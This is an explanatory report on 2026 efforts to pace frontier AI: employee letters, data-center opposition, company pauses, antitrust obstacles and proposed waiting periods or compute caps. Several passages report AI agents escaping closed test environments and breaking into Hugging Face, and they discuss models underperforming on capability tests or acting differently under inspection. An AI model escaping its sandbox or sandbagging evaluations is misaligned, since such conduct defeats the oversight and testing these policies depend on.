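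Signing carried little risk, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous. Some may have worked for companies that hadn't endorsed the letter, and others may have doubted that their employer's approval would last.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer who privately wants a slowdown may assume that her colleagues would think her odd. Now that more than a thousand people in her industry have signed, she and her colleagues have less reason to assume this about each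 other. That could make it easier to start a more demanding action later.

The letter's effect on policy is harder to find. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in August when he demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause, much more than the signers had asked for. The White House accord that followed in September didn't limit the speed of AI development.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
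|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | End a Pentagon contract and rule out weapons work | Bring back Altman and replace the board | Get government support for tools to pace AI |
| Signers | Over 4,000, less than 5% of staff | Over 700, more than 90% of staff | 1,134 at first, later 1,324; about 4% of staff at three companies |
| Cost to signers | Some risk to their careers; about a dozen resigned | Low, because Microsoft offered them jobs | Very low where the employer endorsed it |
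| Result | Google let the contract end, but dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 | Altman returned within days | Wide attention, but no limit on speed |

### The case against the letter

The AI Daily Brief reports that critics accused the signers of four things at once: virtue signaling, naivety about China, seeking regulatory capture, and asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

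Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that it could undermine the safety and transparency that AI rules are meant to secure. A pacing scheme that only the largest companies could afford to follow would protect them from newcomers. O'Callahan, a Google employee who signed the letter, rejects the charge of regulatory capture in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) and believes that every signer he knows is sincere. Sincere people can still end up with rules that favor their employers, so the details of any scheme, which the letter does not give, will matter more than the signers' motives.

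Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia object to concentrated control of AI. Axios reports that they fear it would weaken America and empower a small group of gatekeepers. Just before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, companies began signing a rival letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counted 235 companies that had signed, including OpenAI, which was therefore supporting both efforts. The two could conflict because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it.

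Other critics think the letter is too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called it a step forward but complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that statement but thought far fewer people would have signed if the letter had included the word "stop". In Granovetter's terms, a bolder demand raises people's thresholds, meaning the number of others who must sign before they will.

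The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, went further. He argued that the danger was already so great that nobody should be doing capability research at a frontier company. He denied that this was a prisoner's dilemma, because each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop.

The complaint that the signers could stop by themselves is only partly fair. Someone can consistently want a rule for everyone while refusing to act alone, just as a driver can support a speed limit without driving slower than everyone else. But the signers could have promised to refuse certain work if, say, half the researchers at every leading company made the same promise. That would have been a smaller sacrifice than stopping alone, because it would have bound them only if the others joined, and it would have been much better evidence of what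 they were prepared to give up.

The employees want the government to prepare the tools, but some people in politics want the companies to move first. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all the frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

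### Residents, voters and data centers

Most people can't threaten to withhold work that a frontier company needs, but many agree with the aim. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The survey didn't measure what they would give up for those rules, or whether they would change their vote over them.

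People have been more willing to act against data centers. A new one can make noise, use a lot of water and raise electricity bills for the people who live nearby. These residents are a small group with a lot at stake, the kind Olson expected to organize. They can also attend zoning hearings, sue and vote out local officials.

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, found that opponents had helped block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Together, these projects amount to a little over 2 percent of the $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on AI over five years. Delayed projects may still open, and developers can move blocked ones to other towns. The opposition has also spread beyond the United States.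 Protesters marched against AI data centers in Vancouver in June 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*).

Even a vote against a project may not stop it. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, turned down a giant data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction began soon afterward. A small town can have the legal right to refuse a project but lack the money to defend its decision in court.

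Local opposition would have to block a great deal of new compute to slow AI much. In Gan's simulation, losing a tenth of their research compute would slow companies by only about 5 percent. But a shortage of data centers affects all the American companies at once, so none has to slow down alone, though foreign companies could still gain on them. A shortage also would not give alignment work a larger share of the remaining compute.

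Voters can also take local anger to the state level through elections. In November 2025, after a campaign about electricity bills in which data centers featured heavily, Georgia's voters elected Democrats to two of the five seats on the commission that regulates the state's main power company. The following month, before the winners took office, the existing commission approved a huge expansion of generating capacity, mostly for data centers. Republicans kept their majority on the commission after the election.

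### What the industry spends on politics

AI companies and their investors have put a lot of money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In early 2026, Meta was preparing to spend about $65 million on state races. Anthropic took the other side that February by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

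These sums are large for politics but small for the AI industry. Leading the Future's total for 2025 would have paid for little more than a day of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The fund also doesn't have to persuade the public about AI, because spending heavily against a few candidates can make others reluctant to propose rules, even rules that voters would like. The cryptocurrency industry ran a similar fund in 2024, and its advertisements mostly avoided the subject of cryptocurrency.

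Companies also lobby officials directly. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Lobbyists offer information as well as arguments, and legislators with few technical staff may come to depend on that information.

Well-funded industries sometimes lose political fights. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Much of the industry favored the measure, but state officials of both parties, child-safety groups and musicians had all opposed it. Many of these groups already had members, staff and a reason to care, so nobody had to organize them from scratch.

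### Skills, numbers and legal rights

OpenAI's employees had the most leverage of any of these groups. Their scarce skills gave them leverage because almost all of them were ready to leave together and another company was ready to hire them. The Maven protesters also had skills that Google needed, but there were far fewer of them, and they won a concession that cost the company little.

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have the same scarce skills, but they didn't threaten to withhold them. Their influence depends on officials trusting their expertise. One of thezvi's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that such letters make it politically safer for officials to act. Another thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as the one at OpenAI did, and compared *Pacing the Frontier* to physicists' unsuccessful petitions against nuclear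 weapons.

Residents who blocked data centers relied on legal rights, and relatively few of them were enough because a local board could reject the projects. Voters also have legal rights and are far more numerous, but they have to choose between candidates on many issues at once. The contract workers who train AI models are in the weakest position because they lack scarce skills and, if they count as independent contractors, the protections of American labor law.

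AI employees have leverage because their skills are scarce, and that may not last. Mowshowitz expects them to lose it over time and urges them to organize soon. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said automation was already making protest harder. Zoning boards and voters won't lose their legal powers in the same way, although most have so far worried more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI.

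## Company pledges to slow down and what they changed

The people who run frontier companies can slow those companies down far more directly than employees or voters can. In 2026 several of these leaders said they wanted to, and Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their work.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that a company could make the whole industry safer by competing in it. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei explains how this "Race to the Top" should work. Recruits, customers and the press can push rivals to match responsible practices, and rivals can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Detailed public accounts of the risks also help society oversee the industry. Amodei insists that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

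Under this theory, a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads them, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." A stronger model from Anthropic gives other companies both a safety record to match and a product to beat. He says a company that isn't in the lead can still have some influence, but less.

Whether the trade has been worth it depends on what the industry would look like without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. In Gan's simulation, each additional company makes the race more dangerous, which is evidence against the trade. But companies in that model can't improve one another's safety practices, and Amodei's theory depends on their doing so.

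Outside evaluation is the clearest recent case of AI companies copying one another. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic committed to letting a team from an organization such as METR work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI agreed to do the same within days, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). By the end of the month, six companies had signed an accord that included outside audits. But hosting evaluators costs much less than releasing a model late, so the episode doesn't show that rivals would copy an expensive practice.

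### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument is very close to the pessimist's premise about slowing down alone.

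Anthropic kept a narrower commitment. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical crisis under the revised policy and quotes an appendix under which Anthropic, if it has a lead, must "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The duty ends when the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or when the lead runs out. Carlsmith called this kind of delay "burning a lead". Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the duty might last only a few months, and it presumably wouldn't apply if Anthropic had no lead.

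In the post's scenario, Anthropic has a two-month lead and loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value every day, so its managers look for the cheapest fix before they stop any training. Over two months, the losses would come to about $120 billion, or 8 percent of Anthropic's value when it listed. But on the day Anthropic announced its real delay of November 2026, its shares closed 15.9 percent higher, Ortutay reports, though rumors about its work on encryption may explain some of the rise. An open-ended delay during a crisis would be a much harder test for investors.

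### From an essay to a White House accord

In his first essay, published on September 12, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about aligning stronger ones. Current models do show the relevant faults, so he believed an extra year or two, well used, could now greatly reduce the risk.

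Amodei proposed that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to go slowly, but they don't slow it down. Amodei said some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support because of legal obstacles.

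The heads of rival companies endorsed the essay the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct that evening. None of these messages committed a company to a particular speed. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt.

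On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as in use, and keep it from breaking into other systems,
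- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too, and
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may train or release models. It creates no legal requirements or penalties, though the signers left open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as finished. On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent.

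The signers also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which could help them trust each other. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slower pace because each can quickly see whether its rival has sped up. Under the accord, outside auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so a rival wouldn't necessarily find out if that company sped up.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI delayed

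During its two-week pause that summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the models it was preparing to release. According to The Next Web, OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs during the pause and tested the defenses of its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework.

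OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of AI development across companies and countries. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary at that point, as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place.

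OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of announcing its pause. In late September, it paused training a second time after saying that its agents had again escaped from a closed environment. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements OpenAI made after the first break-in had proved insufficient. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company has since resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training.

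Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had postponed pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In an essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

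Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Rojas adds that the pause was to last until the company improved its filters against misuse, and that Anthropic had restricted its staff's use of one frontier model until it could test the model further. Existing products stayed on sale, including two models released three weeks earlier.

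The remaining measure is a fixed waiting period after training, during which a company may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, each time it trains a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants legislators to require 60 to 90 days.

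Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced any comparable delay, even though Meta has also disclosed that one of its models reached beyond its test environment.

### How much time the delays add

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects the day after Amodei's second essay appeared. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he considers slightly too low. Waiting periods do more if a company keeps them up throughout the takeoff:

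| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures come from the group's simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same simulation to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that a company continues its research during a wait with the best model it has already cleared for use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

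A waiting period before researchers can use the newest model delays their work more as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose, for illustration, that the newest model would let them work at 4 times their unaided speed, while the older model they must use during the wait lets them work at 3.8 times. Work that would have taken 60 days with the newest model then takes 63. Later in the takeoff, each model may be much better than the last. If the newest would multiply their speed by 20 and the older one by only 12, work that would have taken 60 days takes 100.

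Similar arithmetic helps explain why postponing one training run changes so little. The effect depends heavily on how much the next model would speed up research compared with the current one. If the speedup would be 6 percent, going without the model for six weeks sets research back about two and a half days. If it would be 30 percent, the setback is nearly ten days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues, so a run that starts in January can use what the researchers have learned since November. Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" this way.

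Lifland says the estimates for the longer wait are generous in one respect, because they assume the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use many small improvements immediately. All the figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes, but Gould and Bostock still conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hoped for.

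The estimates measure only time, not what Anthropic does with it, including the safety work of the more than 100 technical employees it moved. They also leave out the benefit of better security, which would make it harder for a rival to steal a finished model and save months of work. Lifland sees some value in practicing a waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary. But if only Anthropic waits, its rivals can still reach the same capabilities on their original schedule.

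Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are a few months apart. This can be consistent with Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days, because releasing a model to customers six weeks late could cost Anthropic a lot of sales while hardly changing the date at which AI becomes dangerous. If so, Anthropic also gives up much less of its research lead than the length of the delay suggests.

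### Restraint, retreat or a bid for favorable rules

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been ready to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. The staff transfers make this less likely, because those later stages depend on reinforcement learning and Anthropic moved some of its reinforcement-learning staff to safety work. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by reporting how the company used its compute. Another reader expected an employee to expose a fake pause, and California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about false safety statements.

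A company can also be sincere and still refuse to stop alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the same post, imagines a company that sees about an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it quickly develops powerful AI itself, but only 60 percent if a rival does. By its own estimates, dropping out would make the world less safe. But every company can think this way about its rivals, and if they all do, none stops. A company also needs to justify its confidence in itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, instead of arguing for it.

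Skeptics suspect that the pledges are a strategic retreat. An article from The Conversation, reprinted by EconoTimes, suggests that overstretched companies would welcome time to earn back what they have spent, and that a joint pause could hide a plateau in their models' performance. The evidence from Anthropic doesn't fit a plateau. Ortutay reports that METR, drawing on internal data and interviews with staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

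A shortage of compute is a more plausible motive, at least for OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was straining its capacity, in the same week that Altman raised with his staff the idea of a joint pause. Training less would free some chips for customers. But OpenAI's two actual pauses each followed a security failure, which would have been a good reason to stop even if the company had chips to spare.

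The companies may also want to influence the rules. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. EconoTimes adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. The voluntary delays partly answer Sacks, who had asked for them, but they are small enough that a company interested only in favorable laws might also consider them worthwhile.

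Amodei's position on state laws is harder to reconcile with the idea that he wants weak rules. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. A company trying to escape strict regulation would be more likely to ask Congress to override state laws. Amodei could still favor rules that burden small companies more than they burden Anthropic.

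OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also praise competition, which they say drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company can want both limits and competition only if the limits also bind its competitors.

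### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Its main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24 the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

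In his essay of November 30, Amodei admits to many mistakes over six years of trying to lead without speeding up the field too much, but believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy as a whole. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check at least one such case, its refusal of Pentagon terms that OpenAI and Google accepted. Other sacrifices are harder to judge, because only Anthropic knows what it could have released and when.

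The two sides agree on many of the facts behind the charge but disagree about how to judge the company. Amodei writes that self-improvement has begun at Anthropic and elsewhere, and METR's researchers attribute much of the company's faster progress to help from AI. Amodei compares the risk from AI with what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist, and by that measure a company can race and still do good. Someone who instead asks whether Anthropic's own development is safe can call it unsafe even if every rival is worse.

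Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced measures that only partly address the charge. It will delay its next large training run, but starting on the fifteenth day after each new frontier model finishes training, it may use that model to help build the next one.

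## Laws that hinder or require a common slowdown

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period binds only Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google also agreed to wait, Anthropic would have less reason to fear falling behind, but the agreement might be illegal.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to slow down together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification, because these are so likely to be harmful. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit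 output, since direct competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

Courts have reason to be wary when companies agree to hold back technology, because such an agreement can simply save them the expense of competing. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of having conspired for years to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

Even under the rule of reason, AI companies might not be able to use safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule against its members competing on price by arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." A defendant can argue that its agreement helps competition, but not that competition is too dangerous.

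Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't part of any transaction. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference may only be scale. A company that tested the argument and lost could owe three times the damage it had caused. State attorneys general could sue it even if the federal government chose not to. The prospect of years in court may lead a company's lawyers to advise against a pause that a judge would eventually have allowed.

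The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of its main treaty, bans agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions limits on technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

Article 101 also has an exemption. An agreement is lawful if it

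- improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress,
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit,
- restricts competition no more than necessary, and
- leaves substantial competition in the market.

In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because it would benefit the environment. A pause in AI development would be harder to justify because nobody can measure how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe, whereas the Commission could estimate how much electricity better washing machines would save. Companies must also now judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and they risk fines if they are wrong.

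### Which kinds of cooperation are safer

The legal risk depends on how much the companies promise each other. Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other companies pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. The risk is high if they all sign an agreement to pause. It is somewhere in between if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

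A pause is more likely to last if the companies commit to it, check on each other and punish cheating. But those measures also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need to see what their rivals are doing before they can trust them, so the most useful kind of pause also carries the most legal risk under competition law.

Under antitrust law, sharing test methods is much safer than telling a rival when the next model will be ready, because a better test for dangerous capabilities doesn't limit what anyone builds. American law already gives some protection to registered research ventures and standards bodies, which courts judge under the rule of reason. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

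American courts protect joint lobbying, so companies can also petition the government together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. Rivals can therefore ask Congress to slow them all down, though the law may not let them agree to the same slowdown themselves.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 relies on this distinction. Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illegally agreed to slow development, making the consumers' subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint uses the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating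 on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay on the same day isn't necessarily one. But the suit may make executives more careful about what they say in public, which would also make it harder for them to reassure one another.

### Whether AI companies will get an exemption

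AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce competition law, had already said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

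Some senators were more sympathetic and, earlier in 2026, secured a narrow antitrust exemption in a version of the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). No public record shows that Congress or a federal agency had granted an exemption by early December.

Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed exempting safety cooperation from antitrust law. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several preferred a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One worried that if regulators accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they would soon hear many other excuses.

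The department could issue a letter like that much faster than Congress could pass a law, and could withdraw it if companies abused it. But the letter wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require the slowdown, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

### How a binding rule changes the payoffs

Suppose two AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival slows down, a company earns 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it earns 1 point by racing and 0 by slowing down. A government fine of 2 points for racing would reduce the payoffs for racing to 2 and −1, so each company would do better by slowing down, whatever its rival does.

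The fine deters racing only if the government catches violators often enough. A company gains 1 point by racing in either case, so the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 2 points, and if they catch a tenth, it must exceed 10, which may be more than the company can pay.

A binding rule also reduces what a company loses by slowing down. In the simulation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company loses about eleven times as much from a month's delay when it is late alone as when all the companies are late together, because under a common rule no company loses its place. The rule doesn't cover companies' compute bills, though, and companies outside the country don't have to obey it.

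### Three ways to limit speed

Proposals for a mandatory slowdown differ in what they would limit, and so in how companies could cheat.

| | What the rule limits | Who measures it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build better ones | Auditors who check what the model is doing | Disguise AI research as other work, or release many small upgrades |
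| Cap on research compute | The share of compute that goes to capability research | Auditors who check how the company uses its chips | Relabel research as safety work or customer service |
| Approval by safety case | Training or using a model without good evidence that it is safe | Expert risk assessors, with the government deciding | Make a model seem weaker in tests, or put pressure on the assessors |

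Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The AI Futures Project suggested about nine months. A wait gives people time to notice that a model is misaligned before it can sabotage research or shape its successor. Developers lose little by waiting unless AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object.

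Auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research. An engineer might ask a new model to make a customer product run faster, then use the same code to train the next model. Exceptions for safety research would create more borderline cases, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if companies exploited them.

The AI Futures Project would cap research compute indirectly, by requiring companies to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research. A company could get around the customer minimum by having a friendly customer use its models to produce training data and then buying that data. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

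To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, the group would make them publish the results and most of the code. A company that cheated would then pay for research that all its rivals could use. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published safety work, making it less relevant to their real models. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

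A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government would set a limit. The group's example of a limit is roughly a 1 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover per company per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

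In that example, safety cases reduce the total risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Unlike the other two designs, they reward a company for making its models safer as well as for going slowly. A company could earn permission to move faster by building a less efficient model that people can understand, or by monitoring its models more closely.

### Compute caps or capability thresholds

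In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said a well-run system of safety cases would be ideal. By December it thought safety cases were the wrong approach for now. Lifland, writing for the group, preferred caps on research compute.

The August proposals had already described the main problems with safety cases. Nobody can reliably quantify the risk of an AI takeover, so assessors would have to rely on judgment. Companies would press assessors to be lenient, and a government could use the uncertainty to punish a company it disliked. By contrast, auditors can measure compute, and a cap on the share used for research applies equally to every company. Bribery would also be easier to detect, because a company that used 20 percent of its compute for research under a 5 percent cap would clearly have broken the rule.

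The group admits that a constant cap adds most of its extra time early, when models are less dangerous, although time is most valuable later. The government could tighten the cap as models improve, but it would need to measure their capabilities, and companies might train models to do badly on the tests.

Amodei would instead have the government block models that cross certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. His reasoning is clearest in an earlier essay (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*), which compares AI models to airplanes. Regulators test an airplane and ground it if it is unsafe, but they don't limit how much research its maker does. Amodei also worries that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic tradeoffs. He would limit the government's power to block models to four dangers:

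- cyberattacks,
- biological weapons,
- loss of control, and
- automated research that speeds up the other three.

Under thresholds, a company could continue work that passed the tests, including work that might lead to new medicines. A compute cap would slow that work too.

The disagreement over thresholds and a cap depends partly on how well anyone can test AI for danger. Airplane regulators have decades of crashes to learn from, and a plane can't change its behavior during an inspection, as an AI model might. If AI tests become as reliable as airplane tests, thresholds would cause less needless delay than a cap, but otherwise a dangerous model could pass. Lifland also thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, while Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce it. Someone who wants a slowdown of many years has more reason to choose a blunt limit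 like a cap.

Lifland and Amodei still agree on a lot. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. He also likes the waiting periods but wants them to be longer. He thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, even though that involves difficult judgments, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

### Where American legislation stands

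As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law limiting the speed of AI development. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier companies to disclose more about safety, but those laws don't limit the speed of development either.

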